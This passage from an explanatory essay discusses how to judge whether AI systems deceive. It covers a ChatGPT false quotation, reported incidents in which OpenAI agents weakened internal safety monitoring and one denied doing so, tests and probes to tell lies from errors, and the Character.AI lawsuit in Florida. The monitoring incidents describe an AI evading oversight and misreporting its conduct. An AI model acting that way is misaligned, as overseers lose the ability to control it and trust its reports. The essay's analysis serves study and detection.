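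- If ChatGPT was indifferent to the truth, the state may be correct, or there may be no such state, but changing it makes no difference to what ChatGPT says about its reading.
- In a lie, the state correctly indicates that the essay is missing. A liar would answer yes in either case, so researchers would have to look at the details. The state should affect these, for example by keeping the reply away from anything that Guinzburg could check.

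ChatGPT volunteered a false quotation to the one person who was certain to know it was false, which a careful liar would avoid doing. That counts against a plan to deceive her, though people also lie clumsily. The exchange looks most like indifference to the truth, which reward training that favours pleasing replies would make more likely. It could still be an error, since a network could treat a link as if it were the page behind it.

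### An agent that denied what it had done

A false denial in October 2026 is harder to attribute to indifference. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents running on OpenAI's models weakened the company's internal safety monitoring, and that one of them later denied doing so. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not class them as its most severe.

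An agent remembers an action only if a record of it is still in the text it receives or in another store it can consult. Systems that work for hours often shorten or summarise their earlier text to save space, so an agent that disabled an alarm may later have no record of doing so. A person who disables an alarm and then denies it is almost certainly lying, because people remember disabling alarms. To judge an agent's denial, the first thing to establish is which records it had access to when it answered. If the record of the action was gone, the denial may have been an error, or a guess about what a well-behaved agent would have done. An error is much less likely if the record was still there.

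Even if the record was there, an agent could have produced a denial without using it, as ChatGPT may have done with the essays. To find out, investigators could rerun the end of the session and change what the agent knows about the person asking. In one version the person mentions having the complete log, without revealing what is in it, and in another the person says the log was lost. A mistaken agent has nothing to hide and should deny the action in both versions. An agent trying to avoid discovery has a reason to admit it in the first version and deny it in the second, like the car dealer. An indifferent agent might respond to the wording in either way, so investigators would need many versions to see whether the listener's knowledge made a consistent difference.

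On Dennett's account, this pattern would be good evidence of an intention to deceive. For Davidson, researchers would also need to find one state that represents the listener's knowledge and another that works as a wish to avoid discovery, and show that changing each has its own effect on the denial. For Bratman, the aim would have to last beyond the one answer. It would look like a plan if the agent had also removed traces of its action earlier and kept its later statements consistent with the denial. The agent may have weakened the monitoring only to finish a task, so that act alone is not evidence of a plan to deceive. To apply Ward and colleagues' definition, investigators should ask whether the agent would still have weakened the monitoring if the task had been certain to succeed anyway.

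Even with such evidence, it might be unclear whether the network or a character was responsible. Marks and colleagues describe how a system could deceive people without any character lying. Suppose a network can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Engineers then train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write a version of Alice who knows what happened and pretends not to, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case no character lies, because Bob doesn't know what happened.

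An agent could similarly have learned to answer questions about its conduct as an assistant character that would never interfere with the monitoring. That character would be sincere, and any deception would lie in the switch to it. Probes could help distinguish such a switch from a lie. The character was probably lying if the network represented the action as the speaker's own while writing the denial, but a switch is more likely if it represented the speaker as someone who hadn't done it.

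OpenAI probably did not intend this denial. The tasks were internal, so anyone the agent misled presumably worked for OpenAI. The person who set the task probably did not intend the denial either, unless they asked for it in their instructions. OpenAI is still responsible for finding out what happened and for what its agents do, whether or not the agent lied.

### Chatbot output in court

A lawsuit in Florida raised the question of whose speech a chatbot's output is. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app Character.AI, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself that February after months of conversations with chatbots on the app, including one that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia argued that the app was a defective product. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects speech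 and the public's right to receive it.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech at that stage, because the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech if the output turned out to be speech. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design to continue.

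The court refused to decide in the company's favour before the evidence was in, though people sometimes cite the decision as a ruling that chatbots do not speak. The decision also didn't imply that the messages were meaningless. Garcia's case depended on what they meant to her son, who could read them as ordinary English whether or not anyone intended them. The constitutional argument also required either a speaker who expressed something through the messages or a right of listeners that doesn't depend on a speaker.

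All four candidates were unusually clear here. The company ran the network, the app let users create characters for others to talk to, and the boy's messages shaped what the character wrote back. If the company had written the character's lines, it could have argued much more easily that they were its speech, but denying responsibility for them would have been much harder.

In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google, which she had also sued, told the court that they had agreed to settle. Families in several other states reached settlements at the same time. The Florida case ended without a trial or a final ruling on whether the chatbot's messages were speech, or whose speech they were.
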